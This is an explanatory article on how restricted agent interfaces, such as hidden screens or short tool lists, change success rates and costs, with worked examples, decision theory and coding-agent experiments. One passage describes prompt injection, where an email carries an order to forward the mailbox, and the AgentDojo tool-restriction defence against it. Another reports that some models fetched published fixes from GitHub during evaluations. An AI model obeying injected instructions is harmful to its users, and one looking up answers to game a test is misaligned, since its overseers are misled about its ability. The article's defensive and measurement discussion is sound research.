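# What limited perception and action interfaces cost AI agents in performance

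## What is a restricted agent interface, and how is its cost measured?

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that works on a task in a loop. It receives information about its surroundings, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The agent's interface is everything the model is shown and every action it can take. Developers restrict the interface when they leave out something the environment allows, for instance by hiding the screen or by replacing the mouse and keyboard with a short list of functions. A restriction may prevent the agent from completing some tasks, but it may also make no difference, and sometimes it improves performance. The effect is easy to mismeasure, because a careless comparison can produce any of these results from the same agent.

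### The agent loop and its two limits

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally describes the loop of observation and action for agents that operate a desktop computer. At step t the computer is in a state s(t), which includes every open window and every file on the disk. The agent receives only an observation o(t), such as a screenshot, and uses it to generate an action a(t), such as a click at certain coordinates. The computer then moves to a new state s(t+1), and the agent receives a new observation. The loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or infeasible, or runs out of steps (15 in the paper's experiments). A script then inspects the computer and awards a score between 0 and 1.

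A developer can limit this loop by removing detail from the percept, the piece of information that reaches the agent, or by restricting the set of actions. The software that governs both is the harness, which wraps the model and supplies its percepts, tools (functions the model can call), memory and instructions. The model never receives s(t) itself, only the part that the harness writes into its input, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, so even "full" access is relative.

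Suppose a colleague, Anna, emails asking for half an hour on Thursday afternoon, and the user tells the agent to book it. With full desktop access, the agent sees the screen after every action. It opens the mail program, reads the message, switches to the calendar, finds a gap at three o'clock, creates an event, types Anna's address into the guest field and saves. This takes a dozen steps or more, and one misplaced click can ruin the booking, but the agent can do anything a person at that desk could do.

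Without the desktop, the agent might have only three calendar functions, which list a day's events, create an event and delete one. The harness pastes Anna's email into the prompt, and the agent can complete the task in two calls. But if Anna has put the length of the meeting in an attachment, the agent can't open the attachment or write back to ask her.

An agent can also keep its mouse and keyboard while another program turns each screen into a line of text, such as "Calendar open, Thursday, two afternoon events." This percept is coarse because it omits details such as whether the two events leave three o'clock free. A richer text percept is the accessibility tree, a structured description of the elements on a screen that developers originally made for screen readers.

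Under the most severe limit, the agent writes the whole plan before it has seen the mail or the calendar, and other software then carries the plan out. Here the plan is to read the proposed time, book it if it is free, and otherwise take the next free half hour. This plan works for the email as described. If Anna has written "same time as last week", no branch of the plan covers her message, and the agent cannot read it and revise the plan.

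How restricted an interface is depends on its reach, the set of outcomes the agent can bring about through it, rather than on its number of tools. For example, mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness for coding agents, gives the model only one tool, a command shell, but the agent can use it to compose almost any action on the machine. The calendar agent has three tools but can bring about few outcomes with them.

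Developers restrict agents mostly for security. An agent without a delete function cannot wipe the calendar, however badly it reasons. This is the basis of the security rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its current task needs. Restrictions also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page for the agent to obey. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside data. An agent summarising emails then has a reading function but no sending function, so it cannot obey an injected order to forward the mailbox. The defence fails if the task itself needs the tools the attacker wants. Showing the agent less outside text also reduces the risk of injection. And a human reviewer can check two calendar calls much faster than a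 log of forty clicks at pixel coordinates.

### Capability cost, retention and resource cost

The capability cost of a restriction is the success rate with the full interface minus the success rate with the restricted one, for the same model and the same tasks. Retention is the share of the tasks solved with the full interface that the agent still solves with the restricted one. The two can diverge, as an invented example shows. An agent attempts 100 booking requests like Anna's, once with the full desktop and once with the three functions:

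| | Functions: solved | Functions: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop: solved | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Desktop: failed | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The capability cost is 80 − 68 = 12 percentage points. Retention is 62/80, or 77.5%. Dividing 68 by 80 would overstate retention at 85%, because six of the 68 successes are tasks that the agent failed on the desktop. If there had been 18 such gains instead of six, the capability cost would have been zero, but retention would still have been 77.5%, and a user who relied on one of the 18 lost tasks would still have been worse off. A negative capability cost means that the restriction helped.

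Resource cost is the number of steps, tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which vendors charge for) and dollars an agent uses. Suppose that, over 100 requests, the desktop agent averages 20 steps and 40,000 tokens per request, the function agent averages 6 steps and 17,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $5. Failed requests cost money too, so the useful figure is the total divided by the number of successes. The desktop agent solves 80 requests, so it uses 4,000,000/80 = 50,000 tokens, 25 steps and 25 cents per solved request. The function agent solves 68, so it uses 1,700,000/68 = 25,000 tokens, about 9 steps and 12.5 cents. The restriction therefore lowers the success rate by 12 percentage points and halves the price per solved request.

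Tests of real agents show why token use should be reported separately from pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks and found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task, while pass rates within a model differed by no more than 8 points. *ShellBench* (2026) also found that harnesses differed more in tool use than in pass rate. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) trace the differences in token use to the text a harness sends with every step, the history it keeps and the number of steps the model takes. The harness that sends the least per step can therefore use the most tokens, so prompt length alone is not a reliable measure of total use.

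### The design of a fair comparison

A sound experiment runs the same agent with the full interface and then with the restricted one, keeping everything else the same, including the model, tasks and step limit. It then repeats one of the two runs unchanged, because agents do not behave identically twice.

Experimenters usually skip that last run, but Liu and Han used it as their baseline when they tested seven models in three coding harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks in their set, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating the run with the same harness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses ten times each and found that the scores of identical runs spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not eliminate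 the spread. This variation particularly affects retention. If a second desktop run in the invented example solved only 72 of the original 80 requests, chance alone would lower retention to 90%, so the 77.5% should be compared with that figure.

Pairing the results task by task makes the most of the data. Liu and Han do this with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two interfaces had different outcomes, here 18 losses and 6 gains. If the interfaces were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Detecting smaller differences takes many more tasks. Liu and Han estimate that 45 tasks are enough to detect a 12-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Repeating the runs also helps. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason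 and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

An experiment meant to vary only the interface can change several parts of it at once. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares a full set of tools with a shell alone, and cautions that the instructions, state tracking and validation of the agent's output change along with the tools. Such an experiment measures the effect of the whole action interface and cannot show that the number of tools caused the difference.

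A capability cost measured with one model may not apply to another, so studies need to test several models. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a locked-harness protocol, in which every model runs in the same harness, from a factorial one, in which every model runs in every harness. The locked-harness protocol ranks models but doesn't measure the effect of the interface. The factorial protocol splits the variation in scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness and an interaction between them. The interaction can be large. In Liu and Han's runs, the OpenCode harness trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another.

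Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters overall. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, it often matters more than the choice among frontier models of similar strength. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on one coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), however, fits a statistical model across many benchmarks and finds that the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Both claims can be true if the models in the second study differed greatly in strength, as a spread of 0.45 on the raw score suggests. But gaps between whole products, like the one for Opus 4.5, cannot show how much any single restriction lowers performance.

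### What spoils a comparison

Unequal step limits are the most basic fault. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared a coding agent at 10 steps and at 75, and concluded that it failed at 10 mainly because it ran out of steps. Even an equal limit is not quite neutral, because a step accomplishes more on some interfaces than on others. Creating Anna's event takes one function call or perhaps ten mouse and keyboard actions, so a cap of 15 constrains only the desktop agent. The remedy is to set the cap high enough that neither agent reaches it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, allows two million uncached tokens per task in the set-up described in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models hit that limit only in pathological cases such as endless loops.

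Unequal engineering effort is harder to spot. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. If someone spends a year refining the full interface and an afternoon building the restricted one, the difference in scores will mostly reflect the difference in effort.

A model's score in a harness also depends on its training. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, took open models that their developers had trained on recordings from one harness and ran them in others, with the same cap of 100 turns. One fell from 49.7% in OpenHands, the harness it was trained on, to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. They attribute such drops to the training, since base models without it vary less. That is partly right, but this model's own base version also fell, from 25.2% to 14.0%, so about 11 points of the 29-point gap existed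 before the training. Another model scored 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not parse, so that score is a poor measure of the model's ability.

A score also depends on how many tries it allows. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, pass^k the chance that all k succeed. For a task with c successes in m runs, Bjarnason and colleagues compute

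pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and then average over tasks. With 6 successes in 10 runs, pass@1 is 60%, pass@2 is 1 − 6/45 = 87% and pass^2 is 15/45 = 33%. One real agent in their experiments solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Set one interface's pass@5 against another's single attempt and 18 points appear from nowhere.

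Finally, a benchmark's tasks may not require the capability that the experimenter removed. Epoch AI reviewed the tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop use, and judged that about 15% need only a terminal and that scripts can replace much of the intended screen use in a further 30%. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents solve many such graphical user interface (GUI) tasks from the command line. Removing the mouse will have little effect on scores for these tasks, even if agents need it for others. An experiment can also overstate the loss from a restriction. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, in 71% of their trials. Removing web access in such an experiment would appear to reduce the agents' capability, when it only stopped them from looking up the answer.

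### The benchmarks

SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its change works. The full set has 2,294 tasks, Lite has 300 and is cheaper to run, Multimodal has 517 with visual elements, and Verified has 500 that human reviewers screened. Every model on the Bash Only leaderboard runs on Verified through mini-SWE-agent.

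Most experiments use the Verified variant, which has known flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that require one particular implementation or check for features missing from the task description. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are also broken.

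These flaws probably do less harm to a comparison of interfaces than to a ranking of models, since a bad test fails both versions of the agent. They may still hide a performance loss, because a model that has memorized the fix hardly needs its tools. Strong models also have little room to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 93% and 95% of 391 Verified tasks in each of Liu and Han's three harnesses.

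OSWorld has 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and a script checks the final state of the machine. In 2024, people solved about 72% of the tasks and the best model solved 12%. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that reported scores for several frontier models are now above human level on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected 2025 version. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks and warns that the instructions keep changing, so scores from different dates are hard to compare. The 108 workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) are longer, taking a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and most span several applications, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

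AgentDojo tests agents that use tools on untrusted data. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking), and pairs them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Debenedetti and colleagues separately score success without any attack, which they call benign utility. When a defence takes tools away, the drop in benign utility measures how much capability the agent loses.

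## Why can a narrower interface either lower or raise performance?

A restriction changes two things at once. It can lower the best success rate that any agent could reach through the interface, and it changes how far a real agent falls short of that best. Write B for the best reachable success rate and G for the agent's shortfall. The agent then succeeds at a rate of B − G, and the capability cost splits into two parts:

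capability cost = (B_full − B_restricted) − (G_full − G_restricted)

Decision theory shows that a restriction that only removes information or actions cannot raise the best reachable rate, B. It can either raise or lower the shortfall, G. The restriction improves performance when it reduces G by more than it reduces B.

### The ideal decision maker

An ideal decision maker knows how its environment works and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, so its G is zero. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action to every situation. When a developer removes an action, this eliminates every policy that uses it and adds none, so the best achievable value cannot rise. It may well stay the same, since an agent that only books meetings doesn't need a delete function.

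This argument requires that an agent with the full interface can do everything it could do with the restricted one. The three calendar functions don't meet this requirement under an equal step limit, because one call replaces many clicks. The argument also requires that nobody else reacts to the restriction. For example, a negotiator with no authority to concede may get a better price, and an attacker may not bother with an email agent that cannot send messages.

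The statistician David Blackwell proved the corresponding result for information in the early 1950s, in his work on the comparison of experiments. An experiment, in his sense, is any source of signals about an unknown state of the world. A screenshot is one such source, and a one-line description of the screen is another. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone who saw only A's signals could produce B's by dropping detail or adding noise. In symbols, with s for the state and a and b for the signals,

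P(b | s) = Σ_a g(b | a) P(a | s),

where the garbling rule g does not depend on s. By Blackwell's theorem, B is a garbling of A if and only if every decision maker does at least as well with A as with B, whatever the payoffs and whatever the decision maker believed beforehand.

Half of the proof is that someone who has A can apply g to each signal and then do whatever they would have done with B, so A cannot be worse. In the calendar example, the line "two afternoon events" is a garbling of the screen. Suppose three o'clock is free on half of the days that produce this line. An ideal agent that sees the screen always knows whether it can book three o'clock, while one that sees only the line has to guess and is wrong half the time. If the user only wants to know the number of events that afternoon, the line is as good as the screen.

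The other half of the theorem applies when a developer swaps one percept for another. If B is not a garbling of A, an ideal agent does better with B in at least one decision problem. An accessibility tree can name an unlabelled icon or list items that have scrolled out of view, and a screenshot shows colours and pictures that the tree omits. Neither is a garbling of the other, so the better percept depends on the task, even for an ideal agent.

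### How much value can coarse states and long actions lose?

Theorists use a Markov decision process (MDP) to work out how large the loss in B can be. An MDP has states, actions, the probability of each next state, a reward for each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The value V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from state s, and the action value Q*(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a.

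A state abstraction is a function that merges states, so the agent can't tell them apart. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of someone walking to the far end of an empty hallway. Their left-to-right position doesn't affect the best action, so an abstraction that keeps only the distance walked loses nothing needed to choose that action.

Abel also proves a bound for merging that is only approximately harmless. Suppose that any two merged states have optimal action values within ε of each other, for every action. Suppose too that the MDP is finite, that the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent follows the best policy for the merged problem. Then from every starting state,

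V*(s) − V_merged(s) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)².

In the proof, merging distorts each action value by at most ε/(1−γ). An agent that chooses by the distorted values may overrate one action and underrate another, so a single choice can be up to 2ε/(1−γ) worse than the best one. The agent can repeat this mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another 1/(1−γ).

This guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 2 out of a maximum value of 10. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the maximum value is only 100. The bound is informative only if ε is below (1−γ)/2, which is 0.05 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. Actual losses can be far smaller than this worst-case bound. In Abel's experiments, larger values of ε gave fewer states and lower value on every task, but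 the amount of value lost for a given reduction in states differed from task to task.

By the theorem, a coarse percept is harmless if the states it merges have the same action values. Two screens that differ only in wallpaper meet this condition, so ε is zero and the agent loses nothing by confusing them. The percept "two afternoon events", however, merges days when booking three o'clock succeeds with days when it causes a clash. The value of that booking differs sharply between those days, so ε is large no matter how similar the screens look.

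For actions, the standard model is the option, a multi-step action that Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) formalised. An option consists of the states in which it can start, the policy it follows and a rule for when it stops. Examples are "walk to the door" and a ready-made skill that an agent calls by name. Replacing the basic actions with options can remove every good policy, so Abel asks when a near-optimal one remains. He considers options that can start anywhere in one merged state and run until the agent leaves it, and rates each by the reward the agent earns if it runs the option and then acts optimally. If every merged state has one option that comes within ε of the best behaviour from each underlying state, the loss is at most ε/(1−γ).

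That condition is sufficient, and Abel also proves a necessary one. If the total loss is at most η, the agent must have an option within η of the best in every underlying state. A single region without a good option therefore means the agent cannot be near-optimal in every state. The result is strict because Abel measures loss at the worst starting state. A skill library that works perfectly from 99% of starting states and fails from the rest does badly on this measure, though its average success rate might satisfy users.

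The information an agent needs also depends on the actions it can take. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) shows that an agent can accurately simulate the results of its options from a simplified state if and only if that state is enough to predict each option's effect and whether the option can start. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" moved through a maze using eight ready-made options for walking in compass directions. The ant's full state had 29 numbers. The learned simplified state kept its position and body orientation but discarded most of the detail about its joints, which the walking options already handled. In a simulated pinball task, planning with the simplified state worked about as well as learning from the full one and needed less experience. A developer who has already restricted an agent's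 actions may therefore be able to simplify its percepts while losing little more performance. This does not recover the performance lost by restricting the actions, since both agents in the comparison had the same options.

### What the bounds leave out for a language model

Nobody can calculate these bounds for a language model that operates a desktop. They depend on the optimal action values, which are unknown for any realistic computer task, and a discount factor, which a pass-or-fail benchmark with a step limit doesn't have. Abel also gives a bound for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, which are easier to estimate, but it is looser and grows with the number of states left after merging. He also assumes that the agent starts from a complete description of the state, whereas a desktop agent has only a screenshot or a text description even before anyone restricts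 it.

A deeper limitation is that all of these results concern B. They compare the best policies on two interfaces, and a language model follows neither. Abel makes the same point about agents that learn by trial and error, which cannot learn a good policy that the abstraction has removed and may also fail to learn one that it has kept.

The theory also doesn't account for differences in format, so a developer can change G a great deal without changing B. An exact list of every pixel's colour value is as informative, in Blackwell's sense, as the screenshot. An ideal agent would do equally well with either, but a language model would do worse if it had to read millions of numbers. Similarly, two sets of tools that can achieve the same things may differ in how familiar they are to the model. This is part of the reason scores dropped when Thangarajah and colleagues moved open models to an unfamiliar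 harness.

### Fewer decisions and fewer errors

For a fallible agent, a smaller problem can be worth some loss in B because the agent handles it faster or more reliably. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2008) measured the gain in speed for a program that plans routes on maps where moves sometimes go wrong. The program merges neighbouring positions into clusters, builds options that lead from one cluster to the next, and plans on the resulting coarse map. On a plain grid, it planned about 30 times faster than an exact solver, and its routes cost about 1.25 times the optimum. On a map of a river with a current and a fork, it was about 800 times faster, and its routes cost 1.4 times the optimum.

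The coarse maps were fast partly because they merged states and partly because they treated every move as certain to succeed. On one grid, the second simplification alone cut planning time by more than 99% and made the routes only slightly worse, though they deteriorated as moves became less predictable. An agent with unlimited time should still use the exact solver, but in video games, one of the uses Isaza and colleagues had in mind, a character has to move before that solver finishes.

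Reliability can matter as much as speed. In an invented example, a task takes 20 primitive steps, such as clicks and keystrokes, or 4 calls to ready-made skills. The skills cover 70% of tasks, and the agent cannot do the others with them at all. Each step or call succeeds with probability p, and one error ruins the task. The agent's success rate is then p^20 with primitives and 0.7 × p^4 with skills:

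| Reliability per step | Primitives | Skills | Capability cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35.8% | 57.0% | −21.2 |
| 97% | 54.4% | 62.0% | −7.6 |
| 98% | 66.8% | 64.6% | 2.2 |
| 99.5% | 90.5% | 68.6% | 21.9 |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 69.7% | 28.3 |

The restriction raises the performance of an agent with 97% reliability by almost 8 points but lowers that of an agent with 99.5% reliability by about 22. For both agents, it lowers B from 100% to 70%. The weaker agent's shortfall drops from 45.6 points to 8.0, which more than offsets the 30-point drop in B. The stronger agent's shortfall is only 9.5 points with primitives, so it can gain little from making fewer decisions.

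The two interfaces perform equally well when p^16 = 0.7, which is a reliability of 97.8%. More generally, if skills cover a share c of the tasks and replace n steps with m calls, the break-even reliability is c^(1/(n−m)). With a library that covers 95% of tasks, it would be 99.7%, so the stronger agent would also do slightly better with skills. Whether a restriction helps therefore depends on both the model and the library. If a developer upgrades the model without extending the library, a restriction that used to improve performance can start to lower it.

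Average performance can also improve while some users get worse results. For the agent with 97% reliability, success rises from 54% to 89% on the covered tasks but falls from 54% to zero on the others.

These figures depend on three assumptions. One is that errors are independent, so every extra step adds a fresh risk. Real errors may instead share a cause, such as a misreading of the request. If an agent misunderstands 3% of requests at the outset and makes no other errors, it solves 97% of tasks with primitives and 68% with skills, however many steps they take. Restricting this agent to skills therefore lowers its success rate by 29 points, whereas the agent in the table with a 3% error rate per step gained from the same restriction.

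The example also assumes that a skill call is as reliable as a click. A call may be less reliable, because the agent has to choose the skill and fill in its arguments, and the skill's own code may fail. For the agent with 97% reliability, skills lose their advantage once a call's reliability falls below 93.9%. But well-tested code could make a call more reliable than a click, which would favour the restriction.

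Finally, the calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors raises its effective reliability from 97% to 98.5%. It then solves 74% of tasks with primitives and 66% with skills, so using skills lowers performance by 8 points instead of raising it by almost 8. Primitives may have a further advantage, because an agent that sees the screen after every click can catch an error at once, while a skill may run five steps before the agent sees anything.

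The developer could also offer both interfaces. An agent that used skills wherever they worked and primitives elsewhere would solve 78% of tasks at 97% reliability and 96% of tasks at 99.5% reliability, which is better than it would do with either interface alone. But it would have to know each time which kind of action the task needs. Adding skills to the primitives cannot lower B, but it makes every choice harder.

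### Early experiments with macro-actions

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, studied this trade-off long before language models could use tools. They called a ready-made sequence or routine a macro-action. In *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, McGovern, Sutton and Fagg used macro-actions that respond to events as they run and stop under set conditions. The agent could choose either a macro-action or a single step at every decision.

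Macro-actions can speed up learning in two ways. Amy McGovern and Richard Sutton measured them separately in *Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* and found both effects significant in grid mazes and in a simulated robot task. First, macro-actions change how the agent explores. An agent that picks single steps at random tends to double back, and needs on the order of n² steps to get n squares away from its start, whereas a macro-action that runs to the nearest wall can cover that distance in one decision. Second, macro-actions spread information about rewards faster. In the simplest learning methods, an agent that reaches the goal improves its estimate only for the square just before it, and needs another visit to improve the estimate for the square before that. If the agent reaches the goal with a macro-action that began ten squares away, it can update its estimate for that starting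 square immediately.

The same commitment slows learning when a macro-action leads somewhere useless, because the agent wastes several steps on each bad choice. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard ways of adding macro-actions helped learning only in limited circumstances. A learner that gains options but keeps its single steps has more choices at each decision and must still search the full set of policies. For this reason, Abel recommends that designers often replace the single steps with options instead of keeping both.

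Abel's own experiment tested the quality of the options separately from their number. Four standard learning algorithms had to cross a maze of four rooms and were allowed between 100 and 1,000,000 interactions. With one well-chosen option per room, all four found a near-optimal route even with few interactions. As Abel added options, the algorithms found worse routes with the same number of interactions, although his theorem guarantees that every set still contained a near-optimal policy. More interactions brought the routes back towards the optimum. With randomly chosen options, the learner failed even after a million interactions.

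Abel computed the good options with dynamic programming, which works out the best actions from a complete model of the maze, so most of the work of finding the route was done before any learner started. He wants an abstraction to be easy to construct, make decisions easier and preserve good behaviour, and he shows that any two of these aims are trivial to achieve together. An interface with a single button is easy to build and use, but it usually does nothing useful. A developer who already knows the best action in every state can build a small interface that preserves it, but only after solving the problem. The designer of a short tool list faces a similar difficulty, because choosing the right tools requires knowing in advance what the tasks will need.

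These experiments apply only partly to language models. The learners in the mazes began with no knowledge and built up their estimates over many attempts. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so the faster spread of reward information doesn't help it during a task. But it still has to choose among the available actions, and a long list of tools can lead it to choose badly.

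## Do coding agents lose anything when they keep only one general tool?

Coding agents are a good test of whether having fewer tools helps or harms, because a developer can remove every tool except the general-purpose command shell and the agent can still do almost everything it could before. Removing the other tools hardly changes the number of tasks that recent models solve, but it does change the cost of running the agent, and it can make a weak model less consistent.

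### From purpose-built commands to a bare shell

In 2024, the evidence favoured purpose-built tools. A search in a plain shell can return pages of irrelevant matches, and the shell gives no warning when an edit breaks a file. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced commands designed for language models. Its search commands returned at most 50 results, and its file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. Its edit command checked the new code for errors and rejected invalid edits.

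With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. With a shell alone it solved 7.3%, so the paper's headline gain is 10.7 percentage points. But in that comparison, SWE-agent's prompt included a worked example and the shell agent's did not. With an example, the shell agent solved 11.0%, which reduces the gap to 7 points. The gap is 9 points if neither agent has an example.

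The commands that SWE-agent added alongside the ordinary shell improved the agent's performance but did not let it do anything the shell didn't already allow. When Yang and colleagues removed the edit command, the success rate fell by 7.7 points, although the agent could still edit files through the shell. A badly designed search tool, which showed matches one at a time, lowered the success rate to 12.0%, from 15.7% with no search tool. The agent tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window, the amount of text a model can take in.

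The same project later released mini-SWE-agent, which uses only a shell. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that it has scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. This score can't be fairly compared with the 18.0% from 2024, because it comes from newer models on a different set of tasks, but it shows that a good model can score well without special commands. Determining whether the commands would still improve performance requires running the same model with and without them.

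### Three tool sets in two commercial agents

Yang, Yu and Desell ran that comparison with two commercial agents, Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (using GPT-5.5). Each agent worked with three sets of tools:

- The default set has a shell and separate tools for working with files, including an editing tool.
- The shell set keeps the shell and some tools for reading and searching, but has no editing tools.
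- The single-tool set has only execute_code, which runs Python and shell commands in a session that stays open between calls. The agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which applications offer functions to agents.

The agents attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks, which require changes to existing code, and 93 computation tasks in areas such as data science and numerical methods, which the researchers put together. Each agent attempted every task three times with each tool set, for a total of about 3,500 runs. The researchers deleted each project's version history so that agents couldn't look up the published fix there, and added the grading tests only after the agent finished.

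The table compares the single tool with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper.

| Tasks | Agent | Cheaper alternative | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | Shell set | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | Shell set | +2.5 | −6.7% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | Default set | −1.7 | +14.4% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | Codex | Default set | +0.3 | −19.9% |

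On SWE-bench, Claude Code's pass rate was 1.7 points lower without its default tools, and Codex's was 0.3 points higher. Pass rates stayed within three points of each other across all three tool sets, and none of the differences is statistically significant.

Retention was also high, as far as it can be calculated from the published counts. If a task counts as solved when at least two of three runs succeed, Claude Code solved 49 of the SWE-bench tasks with every tool set, and results differed between tool sets on 9 others. Even if the default tools solved all nine and the single tool solved none, the single tool would still have solved 49 of the default tools' 58 tasks, or 84%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 82% for Codex. The true figures are probably higher, because only one of Claude Code's nine mixed-result tasks had all its successes under one tool set.

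The test was too small to rule out a modest loss. By the same two-out-of-three rule, Claude Code failed 42 of the SWE-bench tasks with every tool set and Codex failed 49, so only about half of the tasks could have revealed any loss. Claude Code solved 92 of the 93 computation tasks with every tool set, which suggests they were too easy to expose a weakness. Liu and Han estimate that 100 tasks with one run each are far too few to detect even a 5-point difference reliably. Three runs per task help, but the test could still have missed a true loss of two or three points.

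Another weakness of the Codex results is that Codex's editing tool can't be turned off, so the researchers could only instruct Codex in the prompt not to use it. Codex mostly followed this instruction. In an audit of one round of runs, it used the tool 4 times with the single-tool set, compared with 344 times with the default set.

### Why the same restriction saves money in one case and not in another

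The single tool is worst at editing. Claude Code can replace a piece of text in one call with its usual editing tool, but with execute_code it has to write a script to make the change. On the SWE-bench tasks, this raised the amount of text the model wrote by 40%. The increase was larger on tasks that needed more editing, rising from about 2,650 extra tokens on the half with smaller patches to about 6,400 on the half with larger ones.

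Failed runs account for most of Claude Code's extra spending. The single tool cost 14.4% more across all 100 tasks, but only 4.1% more on the 49 that Claude Code solved with every tool set. Much of the difference came from long attempts at tasks that no tool set could solve. Editing still took more work on the solved tasks, where the model wrote 44% more.

Codex saved money because it combined several operations in one script. It made 17.1 tool calls per run with execute_code and 22.9 with the default tools, although it called the model about 18 times in both cases. It also used its scripts to filter results before printing them. The 99th percentile of output length fell from about 40,000 characters to 17,000. A harness usually resends earlier output to the model at every later step, so a user can pay for one long search result many times. Codex's input tokens fell by 25%. Claude Code did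 not combine operations on SWE-bench, where it made slightly more calls with the single tool than with the default set. On the computation tasks, which involve little editing of existing code, the single tool cut Claude Code's input tokens by a third.

These savings come from a tool that can carry out several operations in one call, not from having fewer tools as such. For Codex on SWE-bench, the shell set was the most expensive of the three, 4.8% above the default. Yang, Yu and Desell expect the similar pass rates to hold for other agents, but they advise measuring costs again for each one, since costs depend on how a vendor's own tools handle editing and long outputs.

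### Structured tools and consistency

A second experiment tested weaker models and more designs. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, compared six ways of organising roughly the same capabilities. The baseline was a shell. Four designs added something to it:

- structured tools for searching, viewing, creating and editing files
- a search tool that takes requests in plain English
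- a tool for recording hypotheses about the bug
- a scratchpad for notes.

The sixth design replaced the shell with Python code. None of these designs gives the agent a new capability. For instance, the plain-English search is a second copy of the same model that runs ordinary shell searches. Of the 100 Python actions the researchers inspected, 97 matched something shell agents already do, and the other three were broken code.

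Three models attempted 65 issues from SWE-bench Live, a benchmark designed to limit contamination from training data. Each model made ten attempts at each issue with each design, 11,700 runs in total. For any given model, the success rate was similar across all six designs. The designs differed more in consistency, measured here by pass^9:

| Model | Shell only | Shell and structured tools | Python only |
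|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.002 |
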